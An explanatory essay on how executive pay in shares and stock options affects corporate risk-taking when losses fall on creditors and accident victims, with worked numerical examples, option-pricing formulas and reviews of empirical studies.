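# Executive Pay and Risk-Taking When Third Parties Bear the Losses

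## Who gains and who loses when an executive takes a risk?

Executives receive a salary, bonuses and, in most large listed companies, shares or rights to shares. Armour, Gordon and Min (2017), in *Directors' Rewards*, call stock-based pay a centrepiece of corporate governance over the preceding two decades. It is meant to make executives richer when shareholders get richer, but it also affects how much risk executives take. When a risk goes wrong, the people who lose may be neither executives nor shareholders. This can happen at a bank, a chemical plant or a company that develops artificial intelligence.

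A share is part ownership of a company and gives its holder a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its debts. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, and it is worth nothing at expiry if the share price is below that price. With an exercise price of $50, an option is worth $20 at expiry if the share trades at $70, and zero whether the share trades at $45 or at $5. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an executive a share once she meets certain conditions, usually continued employment. In the two bad outcomes, that share is worth $45 or $5, so she still cares how far the price falls.

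Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever the company owes. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out in *Theory of the Firm* that this rule moves the risk of further loss to third parties rather than removing it. A third party is anyone other than the company's shareholders and executives who bears a loss from its decisions, such as a lender, a customer or a taxpayer. Some third parties are outsiders, who have no contract with the company, such as the neighbours of a plant or the victims of a cyberattack.

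The distinction matters because a contract lets people charge for risk. A bank that lends to a shaky company asks for a higher interest rate, so the owners pay for the risk in advance. A neighbour whom the company might harm has no contract through which to charge. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, concede that one common defence of limited liability, that creditors know more about the risks and so can bear them better, does not explain why shareholders are also protected from the claims of accident victims, who never chose to become creditors.

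### Three conflicts

Jensen and Meckling insist that "the firm is not an individual". Talking about what a company wants obscures the different aims of the people involved in it. Three conflicts among these people matter for risk.

The literature begins with executives and shareholders. Jensen and Meckling describe an agency relationship, in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to do a job and gives the agent some power to decide. If both act in their own interest, the agent will sometimes decide against the principal's. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the value still lost despite this spending. If a founder who owns her whole company sells 5% of it, a dollar of company money spent on a grander office now costs her 95 cents, so she spends a little more on the office.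 Such comforts cost her less as her stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling suspected that the larger loss occurs because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, and may avoid them because they are hard work.

An executive may also avoid risks out of fear. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but an executive has one job, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Executive Compensation Affects Firms' Choice of Financing* attributes managers' greater caution to having their own skills and careers invested in one company. Jensen and Meckling observed that a salary resembles a debt the company owes its manager, so it would incline her to protect the company's survival at the shareholders' expense. One remedy they suggested was the stock option, because it pays only in the best outcomes.

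The conflict between shareholders and creditors, by contrast, leads to too much risk. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes lenders 80. If its managers do nothing, shareholders have 20. They could instead take a gamble that leaves the assets at 140 or 40, with equal chances. This lowers the average value of the assets to 90, but shareholders get 60 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 30. Lenders get 80 or 40, which averages 60. Jensen and Meckling express the shareholders' gain as the value taken from lenders minus the value destroyed, here 20 − 10 = 10. Taking a gamble whose gains go to shareholders while much of the loss falls on others is called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own possible loss is tiny.

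Lenders who foresee the gamble can protect themselves by paying less for the company's debt at the outset, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to gamble. Lenders can also write restrictions into the loan, although Jensen and Meckling doubt that any contract could cover every risky decision without the lenders more or less running the company.

Outsiders have neither defence. They depend on the courts, which can collect only what the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies companies and people that are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay for the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell distinguishes two resulting mistakes. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could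 cause billions in losses, when it should not build one at all. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

### The launch

A small example shows the conflict with outsiders. Suppose a company has no debt and is worth 100. Its managers can leave it as it is or launch a product. The product has a 90% chance of succeeding, which would make the company worth 120, and a 10% chance of causing harm of 500 to outsiders. The company would be legally liable for all of that harm but would have only 100 to pay for it.

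| | Probability | Shareholders have | Outsiders lose, after compensation | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Launch succeeds | 90% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Launch fails | 10% | 0 | 400 | −400 |
| Launch, on average | – | 108 | 40 | 68 |

Shareholders who care about the average outcome approve of the risk because it raises their average from 100 to 108, but the total for everyone falls from 100 to 68. Hansmann and Kraakman described this possibility in 1991 in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* ("torts" are civil wrongs, such as negligently injuring someone). They wrote that a hazardous company can be worth owning even though its value to society is negative.

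Shavell's formula shows where the decision turns. A party who weighs only averages goes ahead when

*b* > *x* + *py*,

although the activity is worthwhile only when

*b* > *x* + *pℓ*.

Here *b* is the benefit of the activity, *x* the cost of taking care, *p* the probability of an accident, *y* the party's assets and *ℓ* the harm. In the launch, *b* is 18 (a 90% chance of gaining 20), *x* is zero, the expected penalty *py* is 10 and the expected harm *pℓ* is 50. The launch goes ahead because 18 exceeds 10. Shareholders would refuse only if they bore more than 180 of the harm, since a 10% chance of losing 180 cancels the expected benefit of 18, but they can lose at most 100. Raising the damages does not help, because even if the harm were 5,000 and the court awarded it in full, shareholders would still expect to end up with 108.

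The law in this example is as strict as it can be, so weak law is not the cause of the outcome. *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (Armour and Gordon, 2012) sets out the conditions under which a rising share price is also good for society. One is that law and regulation make a company's cash flows reflect its social costs. In the launch, the company's cash flows reflect only the first 100 of the 500 in harm.

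Now put an executive in charge. Her pay is all salary, and losing her job would cost her 1. The launch offers her nothing if it succeeds and a 10% chance of losing 1, so she turns it down. Her shareholders miss an expected gain of 8, which is an agency cost of the most ordinary kind, while outsiders escape an expected loss of 40 without ever hearing of it. The board then gives her 2% of the shares. Her holding gains 0.16 on average from the launch, more than the 0.10 she stands to lose with her job, and she approves. The award has cured the conflict between executive and shareholders, and it has cost everyone together 32. (Finance researchers measure such incentives by delta, the dollar change in an executive's holdings when the share price rises by 1%, and vega, the dollar change when the annual volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point.)

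Pay that makes executives think like shareholders can hurt creditors, because it also gives executives a reason to shift risk onto them. John and John (1993), in *Top-Management Compensation and Capital Structure*, therefore argue that the best pay package depends on a company's conflicts with its other contracting parties as well as on the conflict between managers and shareholders. Lenders can press for such a package or charge more without it, but no one in the negotiation represents outsiders.

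Debt makes matters worse for accident victims. Suppose the company had the same 100 in assets but owed 60 to secured lenders, who collect before accident victims in bankruptcy. Shareholders would start with 40 and expect 54 from the launch (90% of 60), a gain of 14 instead of the 8 they would expect without debt. The lenders get their 60 back whether the launch succeeds or fails. The extra 6 comes entirely from the victims, who would collect 40 after a failure instead of 100. Hansmann and Kraakman give this as a reason why limited liability encourages hazardous companies to borrow.

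The other mistake Shavell describes, taking too little care, appears if the managers can test the product first. If a test costs 10 and halves the chance of failure to 5%, it raises the expected total for everyone from 68 to 84. But shareholders would expect 95% of 110, or 104.5, which is less than the 108 they expect without the test. A negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care owes nothing, changes this. If the test counts as proper care, a company that runs it keeps its remaining 90 even when the product fails, so shareholders expect 109 and choose to test. Shavell proves more generally that negligence rules can lead companies to take good care even when they could not pay for the whole harm. But the rule does not stop the launch, which still reduces the expected total from the original 100 to 84, and the victims of a carefully tested product get no compensation.

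Compulsory insurance would deter the launch. Full cover at a fair price would cost 50, the average harm, and leave shareholders with 68 on average, the same as the total for everyone, so they would refuse to launch. They would never buy the cover voluntarily, because most of the premium pays for losses that they could otherwise leave to the victims. But an insurer that cannot observe a company's precautions cannot reward them, and a fully insured company then has little reason to take any. Shavell lists other remedies that also have limitations. Safety regulation works only as well as the regulator can design it, and minimum-asset rules shut out some companies that would gladly have paid for the expected harm. The threat of prison can deter people whom no fine could, although it is costly to impose. Legislators have not settled the matter. The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States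 of Incorporation* (2025) summarises proposals by the legal scholar Verstein under which states might require insurance or a capital buffer, give accident victims higher priority in bankruptcy, or make shareholders cover part of what a company cannot pay.

### What the example leaves out

The table's total for everyone should also include the benefit to customers, who usually value a successful product at more than its price. The launch would be worthwhile overall only if this surplus exceeded 32 on average. A vaccine might easily produce that much, but a slightly better version of an existing product probably would not. The example therefore shows only that shareholders' approval is no evidence that risky launches are good, not that such launches are bad in general.

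An executive who dreads hurting people may also refuse the launch, whatever her pay. Jensen and Meckling's theory allows for this, since it assumes that managers value things other than money, such as charitable giving. It also implies that her pay determines how much she gives up by acting on her conscience. On salary alone, she loses nothing by refusing. She gives up an average of 0.16 if she owns 2% of the shares, and 1.6 if she owns 20%.

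The example also assumes that courts always identify the culprit and award damages for the full harm, which real courts often fail to do. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers tended to conflate. If victims of the launch could prove their case only half the time, the company's expected payment would fall from 10 to 5 and shareholders would expect 113. A long delay before the harm appears can also lower the expected payment. Hansmann and Kraakman note that some hazards stay hidden for many years, while American state law commonly lets victims pursue the former shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years.

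Scholars disagree about how often companies leave victims unpaid. Schley, defending limited liability, calls it a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small firms formed at a noticeably higher rate in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, as one would expect if owners were keeping dangerous work in companies with few assets. That evidence is indirect, since a count of new firms doesn't show why their founders kept them small. Schley's question is a strong objection to the idea that companies routinely leave strangers to bear their losses, but it is weaker in the case of the launch, which harms no one nine times in ten.

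## How does pay change an executive's appetite for risk?

The executive who approved the launch after receiving 2% of the shares considered only average outcomes. Few people judge risks to their own savings that way. Someone who could lose most of what she owns may well refuse a gamble that her shareholders would welcome, and paying her in shares or options changes both what she can win and what she can lose. Analysts can calculate how the market value of her pay moves with the share price, but they have to assume how much she minds those movements. Theories of executive risk-taking differ mainly in that assumption.

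### Delta and vega

An executive's delta is her dollar gain from a 1% rise in the share price. Her vega is her dollar gain from a one-percentage-point rise in the share's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns), say from 40% to 41%.

For options, researchers get both numbers from the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*. If the share pays no dividend, the option is worth

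*C* = *S* N(*d*₁) − *K* e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂),

where

*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*.

*S* is the share price, *K* the exercise price, *T* the number of years to expiry, *r* the interest rate and *σ* the volatility. N(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. The second term is the exercise price in today's money, multiplied by the probability that the holder ends up paying it. The first term is today's value of the share she would then receive. (The probabilities are those that would apply if the share earned only the interest rate on average.)

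Suppose an option has five years to run, the share price and the exercise price are both $100, volatility is 40% and the interest rate is 4%. Then *d*₁ is 0.671 and *d*₂ is −0.224, so the option is worth 74.9 − 33.7, or about $41.2. Its value rises by N(*d*₁), about $0.75, for each dollar the share price rises. A dollar is 1% of the share price, so delta, the change in value for a 1% rise in the share price, is also 0.75. Vega, the change in value for a one-percentage-point rise in volatility, is 0.71. It equals *S*√*T* times the height of the normal curve at *d*₁, divided by 100. A share at the same price has a delta of 1 and, in a company with little debt, a vega near zero.

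The option has a vega because its value is convex, meaning that it rises more after a gain in the share price than it falls after an equal loss. If the share price rises from 100 to 150, the option gains 40.9, but if the price falls to 50, the option loses only 31.3. An equal chance of either price leaves the average share price at 100 but raises the option's average value from 41.2 to 46.0.

An option's convexity fades as the share price rises further above the exercise price. The table holds the exercise price at 100 and the time to expiry at five years.

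| Share price | Option value | Delta | Vega | Vega as a percentage of option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 41.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 127.1 | 1.85 | 0.63 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 320.4 | 3.95 | 0.30 | 0.1% |

At a share price of 400, the holder is almost certain to exercise, so her option is close to a share bought on credit, and she loses nearly as much as a shareholder when the price falls. Vega also falls as the option nears expiry. With the price at 200 and one year left, it drops to about 0.10. An executive whose company has done well since she received her options may therefore hold very valuable options with very little vega relative to their value.

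*The Sensitivity of CEO Wealth to Equity Risk* (Guay, 1999) found that options make chief executives' wealth considerably more sensitive to volatility, while ordinary shareholdings do not. *Estimating the Value of Employee Stock Option Portfolios and Their Sensitivities to Price and Volatility* (Core and Guay, 2002) showed how to approximate delta and vega from a company's latest public filings, which made both practical to compute for thousands of executives. Both measures rest on the Black-Scholes assumption that the holder can trade the share freely and so cancel out the option's risk, which an executive usually can't do.

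### What an option is worth to its holder

*Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2002) distinguishes an option's cost to the company from its value to the executive. The cost is what the company could have received by selling the option to an outside investor, roughly its Black-Scholes value. The value to the executive is the option's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed cash payment she would find equally attractive. This is less than the cost when she dislikes risk, has much of her wealth in the company and can neither sell the option nor hedge it with an offsetting trade. The gap explains why executives often exercise options early, giving up some of the options' Black-Scholes value.

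Higher volatility raises the price an investor would pay for the option, but it can also widen the discount the executive applies to its value. A vega of 0.71 calculated for the investor may therefore be smaller for the executive, or even negative. Billings, Moon, Morton and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* that options a manager can neither sell nor easily hedge leave her wealth even less diversified, which exposes her more to the company's risk and can reduce her appetite for it.

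In the launch example, suppose the CEO holds 1% of the shares and her job is not at risk. Her holding is worth 1 without the launch, 1.2 if the launch succeeds (a 90% chance) and 0 if it fails. Suppose also that her satisfaction, or utility, is the natural logarithm of her total wealth, an assumption that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Doubling her wealth would then raise her utility by as much as halving it would lower it, whatever she starts with, and losing nearly all of it would lower her utility far more.

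If she has outside wealth of 1 (savings, a house, other investments), refusing the launch gives her ln 2 = 0.693. Launching gives her

0.9 × ln 2.2 + 0.1 × ln 1 = 0.710,

so she accepts. With outside wealth of only 0.1, refusing gives ln 1.1 = 0.095 and launching gives

0.9 × ln 1.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.006,

so she refuses. Now replace her shares with options over 1% of the company, with an exercise price of 100, that settle as soon as the result is known. They pay 0.2 if the launch succeeds and nothing otherwise. She compares ln 0.1 = −2.303 with 0.9 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −1.314, and accepts.

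| Outside wealth and holding | No launch | Success | Failure | Certainty equivalent of launching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 1% of the shares | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.03 | Accepts |
| 0.1, with 1% of the shares | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.01 | Refuses |
| 0.1, with options over 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | Accepts |

The middle columns show the CEO's total wealth. The CEOs in the top two rows hold identical shares, with the same delta and vega, but make opposite decisions. The CEO's decision switches when her outside wealth is about 0.46, a little under half the value of her shares.

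A bigger shareholding can also turn a yes into a no. With logarithmic utility, only the ratio of outside wealth to shares matters, so a CEO with outside wealth of 1 accepts the launch if she owns 1% of the company but refuses if she owns more than about 2.2%. Boards that hand out ever more shares to strengthen an executive's incentives may, past some point, be making her more timid. (Logarithmic utility is also fairly mild by the standards of this literature. If her utility is −1/*w*, where *w* is her wealth, even the CEO with 1% of the shares and outside wealth of 1 refuses.)

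The options in the bottom row are a special case because they are worth nothing without the launch, so the CEO has no option value to protect. If they had five more years to run and she could count them at their Black-Scholes value, options over 1% of the company would be worth about 0.41 without the launch, 0.57 after a success and nothing after a failure. A CEO with outside wealth of 0.1 would still launch. With options over 5% on the same terms, she would refuse because she would have 2.06 to lose, so giving her five times as much vega would reduce her risk-taking.

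### When options make executives bolder

*The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies* (Smith and Stulz, 1985), an early treatment of managers' pay and risk-taking, examines why some large companies hedge and others do not, even when they face similar risks. An airline hedges, for example, when it fixes its fuel price in advance. Smith and Stulz's explanation included taxes, the costs of financial distress, and the manager's own pay.

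A manager's appetite for risk depends on how her utility varies with the company's value. Suppose that hedging costs nothing and leaves the company's average value unchanged. If her utility is concave in the company's value, so that each further dollar adds less than the last, she hedges all the risk she can. This is the case for a risk-averse manager paid in shares. If options make her wealth convex in the company's value but her utility remains concave, she still dislikes risk, though she may leave some of it unhedged when hedging would lower her average pay. She welcomes risk for its own sake only if the convexity of her pay outweighs her dislike of risk, making her utility convex too. The popular argument for options rests on the assumption that her utility has the same shape as her pay.

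Ross (2004) made this contest exact in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*. Let *f*(*x*) be the executive's wealth when the share price is *x*, let *f*′ be its slope and let *f*″ be its curvature. Her aversion to small gambles on the share price is then

*A*(*f*) × *f*′ − *f*″/*f*′,

where *A*(*f*) is her ordinary aversion to small gambles with her own money at that level of wealth. With logarithmic utility, *A* is one divided by her wealth.

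The formula shows three effects. A convex pay schedule makes the executive more willing to take risks, which is why people recommend options. A steeper slope makes her more cautious because each swing in the share price has a larger effect on her wealth, which Ross calls magnification. A grant also changes how rich she is, and most people become more willing to risk a given sum as they grow richer. This wealth effect usually favours risk-taking, but it weakens if the options expire worthless and leave her poor. Ross describes the belief that options always make people more willing to take risks as folklore, and proves that no pay schedule has that effect on everyone who maximises expected utility.

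We can apply his condition to an executive with logarithmic utility who holds the five-year options and counts them at their Black-Scholes value. When the share price is 100, she accepts a small, fair gamble on it only if her outside wealth is more than about 2.8 times the value of her options. Once the share price has doubled, she needs outside wealth of more than about 7.6 times their value. The options have a positive vega in both cases, so a positive vega alone does not determine whether she will accept more risk.

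An executive can often adjust her risks as the expiry date approaches, which makes the problem harder. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) studies a risk-averse manager paid with a call option (an option to buy) on the assets she controls. She can change their riskiness at any moment, but she cannot hedge the option itself. Her best policy leaves the option either deep in the money, with the assets worth far more than the exercise price, or deep out of the money, with the assets worth far less. Under this policy, the assets' volatility goes to infinity as their value approaches zero.

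A simplified version shows why. Suppose a manager has outside wealth of 1, logarithmic utility and options over 1% of a company with an exercise price of 100, and can take any fair gamble before the options expire. If the company finishes at 100, her options are worthless, so she has little reason to protect that value. Starting from 100, her best gamble has a 63% chance of leaving the company worth nothing and a 37% chance of leaving it worth 272. Above 272, she takes no fair gamble because she has too much to lose.

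If she instead holds options over 5% of the company, her upper target drops from 272 to about 191, and the chance of ruin that she accepts drops to 48%, which is still reckless. This agrees with Carpenter's finding that more options lead a manager to reduce volatility, sometimes below the level she would choose if she were investing her own money. The model fits a fund manager, who can trade continually, better than it fits the head of a manufacturer, who may face one irreversible decision in five years. Even so, it gives creditors and outsiders a reason to watch an executive whose options have collapsed in value, because she has almost nothing left to lose from them and only a very large success would restore their value.

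In *Executive Compensation and the Incentives to Increase Firm Risk*, Shue (2011) also says that, in theory, options could lead a risk-averse CEO to take either more or less risk. Her estimates point towards more risk, as a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8–4.2%.

### Debt turns shares into options

Even an executive who has never been granted an option holds something very like one if she owns shares in an indebted company. Black and Scholes pointed out in their 1973 paper that such shares are an option on the company's assets. When the debt falls due, shareholders can repay it and keep the remaining assets or, because their liability is limited, leave the assets to the lenders. The repayment is equivalent to the option's exercise price.

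Using the same numbers as before, suppose a company has assets worth 100 with a volatility of 40% and owes a single payment of 100 in five years. With interest at 4%, its shares are worth 41.2 and its debt is worth 58.8. If the managers swap the assets for others that are also worth 100 but have a volatility of 41%, shareholders gain 0.71 and lenders lose 0.71. If they raise volatility to 60%, the shares rise to 54.7 and the debt falls to 45.3. The total value is still 100, so this is pure risk-shifting from shareholders to lenders, and an executive paid only in shares gains from it. Options on these shares are options on an option, so they make her pay even more convex.

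With outside wealth of 0.1 and 1% of the shares, the CEO refused the launch when the company had no debt, but she accepts it if the company has the same assets and owes 60 to secured lenders. Her shares are then worth 0.4 without the launch, 0.6 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Her expected utility is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.551 with the launch, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 without it. Any secured debt above about 32 would lead her to accept. Replacing her shares in the debt-free company with options whose exercise price is above about 32 would have the same effect, because the calculation is the same.

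If the company borrowed the 60 and paid it out as a dividend, she is even keener to launch. Her share of the dividend raises her outside wealth to 0.7, and that money is safe if the launch fails. Shareholders of a hazardous company can make a nervous CEO more willing to take its risks by having the company borrow and pay them a dividend, without changing her contract.

Shares can also resemble options when a company has no loans, because victims' claims act like a debt that exists only in the bad outcome. A failed launch causes harm of 500, and limited liability lets shareholders abandon the company to the resulting claims. If shareholders had to pay in full, a 1% holding would go from 1 to −4 after a failure, and a CEO with outside wealth of 1 would face bankruptcy. No CEO with logarithmic utility would accept a 10% chance of that for the sake of 0.2. The share looks like a straight-line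 claim on the company's value only because the usual calculation stops at zero and leaves out the victims' losses.

### Why shareholders pay for boldness

Shareholders have a legitimate reason to want options in a CEO's pay, since their wealth is diversified and hers is not. Review of Finance's *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* summarises a model of pay by Dittmann, Yu and Zhang that includes this difference. In the standard model, a CEO chooses how hard to work, which affects the average share price. In theirs, she can also take actions that make the price more variable. Without enough incentive, she takes too little risk from the shareholders' point of view, and the best contract has to correct that. Another explanation in the summary for the popularity of options is that CEOs may be loss-averse, meaning that a loss pains them more than an equal gain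 pleases them, and an option limits its holder's losses.

In the launch, shareholders can get the CEO to take the risk at little cost. The CEO with outside wealth of 0.1 and 1% of the shares refuses the project, even though it would gain shareholders 8 on average. She accepts if she keeps her shares and also receives options over about 0.7% of the company, with an exercise price of 100 and settlement as soon as the result is known. These options cost shareholders only about 0.12 on average, so any board looking after its shareholders would grant them. Outsiders then face an average loss of 40, which they would have avoided had she refused the project.

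Options cannot always achieve this result, however. Suppose the same CEO has the more cautious utility of −1/*w*. Refusing the launch gives her −1/1.1, or −0.91. The 10% chance of ending up with 0.1 alone contributes −1, so no number of these options added to her shares can make launching attractive. The board would have to reduce what she loses in a failure, by taking away some of her shares or by promising her a payment if the company collapses. Severance pay and a guaranteed pension can reduce her loss, provided that the company or someone else can still pay them.

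Options also don't encourage every kind of risk equally. Armstrong and Vashishtha (2011), in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, distinguish systematic risk, which moves with the whole market, from idiosyncratic risk, which is particular to one company. They argue that a risk-averse CEO with a high vega has a stronger reason to add systematic risk, because she can hedge much of it in her private portfolio, for instance by holding fewer other shares, and still keep the extra value of her options. She can't hedge against a defective product or an explosion at one plant in this way. By this reasoning, options should push CEOs towards expansion in cyclical industries more strongly than towards a hazard like the launch, unless they have nothing to lose if it fails, like the CEO in the bottom row of the launch table.

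## Do stock options make executives take more risk?

In theory, options can lead an executive to take more risk or less, depending on her wealth and what she already holds. Researchers have plenty of data to test this, since American listed companies disclose their top executives' pay every year and anyone can calculate how much a share price moves. By 1987, researchers had found that companies whose executives hold more options tend to be riskier. Much of the later research is about which causes the other.

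### Boards choose pay to suit the risk

A correlation between stock options and risk does not show that options make executives take more risk. For example, a drug company's board could double the CEO's options because its laboratories have produced three promising compounds and it wants her to test them all. If the share price became more volatile over the next year, it might have done so even if the board had paid her in cash. A researcher who compared this company with a stable water utility would find that options and risk were correlated, but could not tell from this whether the options had any effect.

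Other explanations fit the same pattern. Armstrong and Vashishtha point out that companies may use options to attract people who don't mind risk, and who might take risks under any contract. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* (2010) that riskier financial firms may pay more because risk-averse managers want compensation for holding a stake in them.

In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) tried to separate the effect of pay on company policy from the effect of policy on pay. They estimated equations for pay and policy together and controlled for the CEO's delta. CEOs with a higher vega put relatively more money into research and development and less into plant and equipment, ran more focused companies, and borrowed more. Coles and colleagues described this link from pay to policy as strong and causal. Riskier policies also generally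 led to pay with a higher vega and a lower delta.

Equations like these can separate cause from effect only if some variable affects one side and has no direct effect on the other. Researchers largely have to assume they have found such a variable. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that Coles and colleagues had to assume that the riskiness of a company's business environment doesn't affect its choice of projects. That is hard to believe of the drug company, or of most others. The 2006 results usefully show which policies go with a high vega, but they are weaker evidence that the vega caused those policies.

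The direction of the bias is unclear. If boards raise vega when business becomes riskier, a simple correlation overstates the effect of options. But Gormley and colleagues found that boards lowered vega after a new legal risk appeared, which would make the correlation understate the effect.

### Grants that grow on a schedule

The ideal experiment would assign options at random. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, use the timing of multi-year grant plans as a partial substitute. Many boards plan option grants for several years at a time, most often two. Under a fixed-value plan, the CEO receives options worth the same amount each year until the cycle ends, and then the grant usually jumps. The date of the jump depends on when the previous cycle began, so it should have little to do with the company's opportunities that year.

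Shue and Townsend's data cover CEOs of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 1992 to 2010. A CEO might negotiate a new cycle early because she expects a good year, so they predicted each start from the length of her previous cycle instead of using the actual date. In the predicted years, the value of new options grew by about 15% more than in other years, and volatility also rose more. A 10% increase in new options raised volatility by about 3.8%, which would take a typical company's volatility from 29% a year to about 30%.

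A second test uses fixed-number plans, which give the CEO the same number of options each year, so the grant is worth more when the share price rises. Suppose she receives 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the price then rises by 20% in each of the next two years. Her third grant is worth $1.44 million, while a CEO on a fixed-value plan still receives $1 million. Part of any such rise reflects the whole industry's performance, which neither CEO controls. Shue and Townsend therefore compared how risk changed in the two groups after good and bad years for their industries. This test's estimate was between 2.8% and 4.2%, depending on how long after the grant they measured volatility.

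The two tests could fail for different reasons, so their agreement is reassuring. The first would mislead if new pay cycles coincided with other events at the company. But Shue and Townsend found no significant change in product announcements, business expansions, maturing debt or CEO departures in the predicted years, and volatility rose significantly only when option pay rose. The second would mislead if companies with fixed-number plans reacted differently to industry booms for some other reason, but the two groups reacted alike in years when the same companies used neither kind of plan.

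Gormley and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of Shue and Townsend's work, object that it assumes boards choose the type and length of these plans without regard to the consequences. Shue and Townsend say they need only assume that boards, whatever their other reasons for choosing a plan, don't set the length of one cycle based on the risks they expect to be available at the start of the next. That assumption seems plausible for a routine two-year cycle, though nobody can observe what a board anticipated.

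Shue and Townsend calculate that increased borrowing accounts for 45–46% of the extra volatility in share prices. After a 10% increase in new options, companies raised their total debt relative to assets by about 1.3%, and more debt makes shares more volatile even if the business itself doesn't change. The source of the rest is unclear because the estimates for investment are too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell.

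Extrapolating these estimates very far would be a mistake, because they describe grants that grow by 10–15%. Taken literally, the first test implies that doubling a CEO's new options would raise volatility from 29% to about 37%. Yet options grew to roughly half of S&P 500 CEOs' pay by the end of the 1990s, while the volatility and borrowing of large public companies stayed about the same over the sample period. Shue and Townsend infer that other forces must have been at work, perhaps pushing executives towards caution. They also accept that a very large grant could make a risk-averse CEO more timid. The effect of new options was three to five times greater when they were large relative to the options the CEO already held, which suggests that a CEO with many old options responds less to another grant.

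### The accounting change of 2005

Before the end of 2005, an American company could usually grant options without reporting an expense if the exercise price equalled the share price on the day of the grant. A new accounting standard, FAS 123R, then required companies to deduct the options' fair value from their reported profits. This changed the accounting for options but not their cost to shareholders or their effect on a CEO's incentives.

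Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, used the accounting change to examine why boards had granted options. The share of options in CEO pay fell by about 17 percentage points on average, and it fell most where the accounting charge would have been greatest. Research spending and growth prospects made little difference to the size of the cut, although firms with the most to gain from risk should have kept their options if boards had granted them to encourage it. Boards replaced the lost options with bonuses, restricted shares and other long-term awards, so vega fell significantly while delta changed only modestly.

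A CEO who keeps her exposure to the share price but loses convexity should become more cautious. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that CEOs did. Vega fell, but borrowing, investment and the companies' overall risk showed no matching decline.

That result is evidence against options being a powerful cause of risk-taking, but the experiment has serious faults. The new standard applied to every company at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to show how risk would have changed without it. Companies also had years of warning, and Gormley and colleagues note that more than a hundred had chosen to report options as an expense as early as 2002. Shue and Townsend point out that many of the replacement awards were performance-vesting shares, which pay nothing below a target and increasing amounts above it. Such an award is rather like an option, so convexity may have fallen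 by less than the measured vega did. Executives also generally kept the options they already had.

Later research on the same event used comparison groups and reached a different answer. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* examines hedging by oil and gas companies. Those that had paid their CEOs in options hedged much more after the change, compared with companies that had not used options or were already expensing them voluntarily. Hedging reflects a manager's choices more directly than share volatility does, although hedging the price of oil is only one kind of decision in one industry.

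*CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* covers risk more broadly and reports that total risk fell by 8% at the companies the change affected. These companies closed riskier divisions and moved towards safer ones that the market valued less highly relative to their assets, but they did not invest much less overall. The paper attributes the decline to companies where neither other incentives nor good governance made up for the lost options. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hayes and colleagues, who found that the average board did replace the options. The comparison groups are imperfect, because companies that relied on options before 2005 may already have been changing differently from those that didn't.

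### New dangers, old incentives

Some researchers use sudden changes in CEOs' circumstances other than changes in pay, and test whether CEOs who already had a high vega respond differently from those who had a low one.

In the mid-1990s, a court ruling gave companies in Delaware, the legal home of many large American firms, more protection from hostile takeovers. An executive who no longer fears a takeover has more freedom to avoid risk. According to *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* (Low, 2009), managers cut their companies' risk by 6%, mainly in companies whose CEOs had a low vega, meaning their wealth depended less on the volatility of the stock. In Low's 2006 working paper, the reduction was more than 10% in those companies and 5% overall. The added caution destroyed shareholder value, and boards responded by strengthening incentives to take risks.

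Although the ruling was outside the companies' control, their boards had chosen how much vega to give their CEOs. A board that chose little vega may have overseen a mature business with plenty of room to reduce risk, or may have hired a cautious CEO who was waiting for the chance to do so. Low's evidence also concerns executives who reduced risk. It suggests that vega discourages them from doing so, which is not quite the same as encouraging a contented executive to take new risks.

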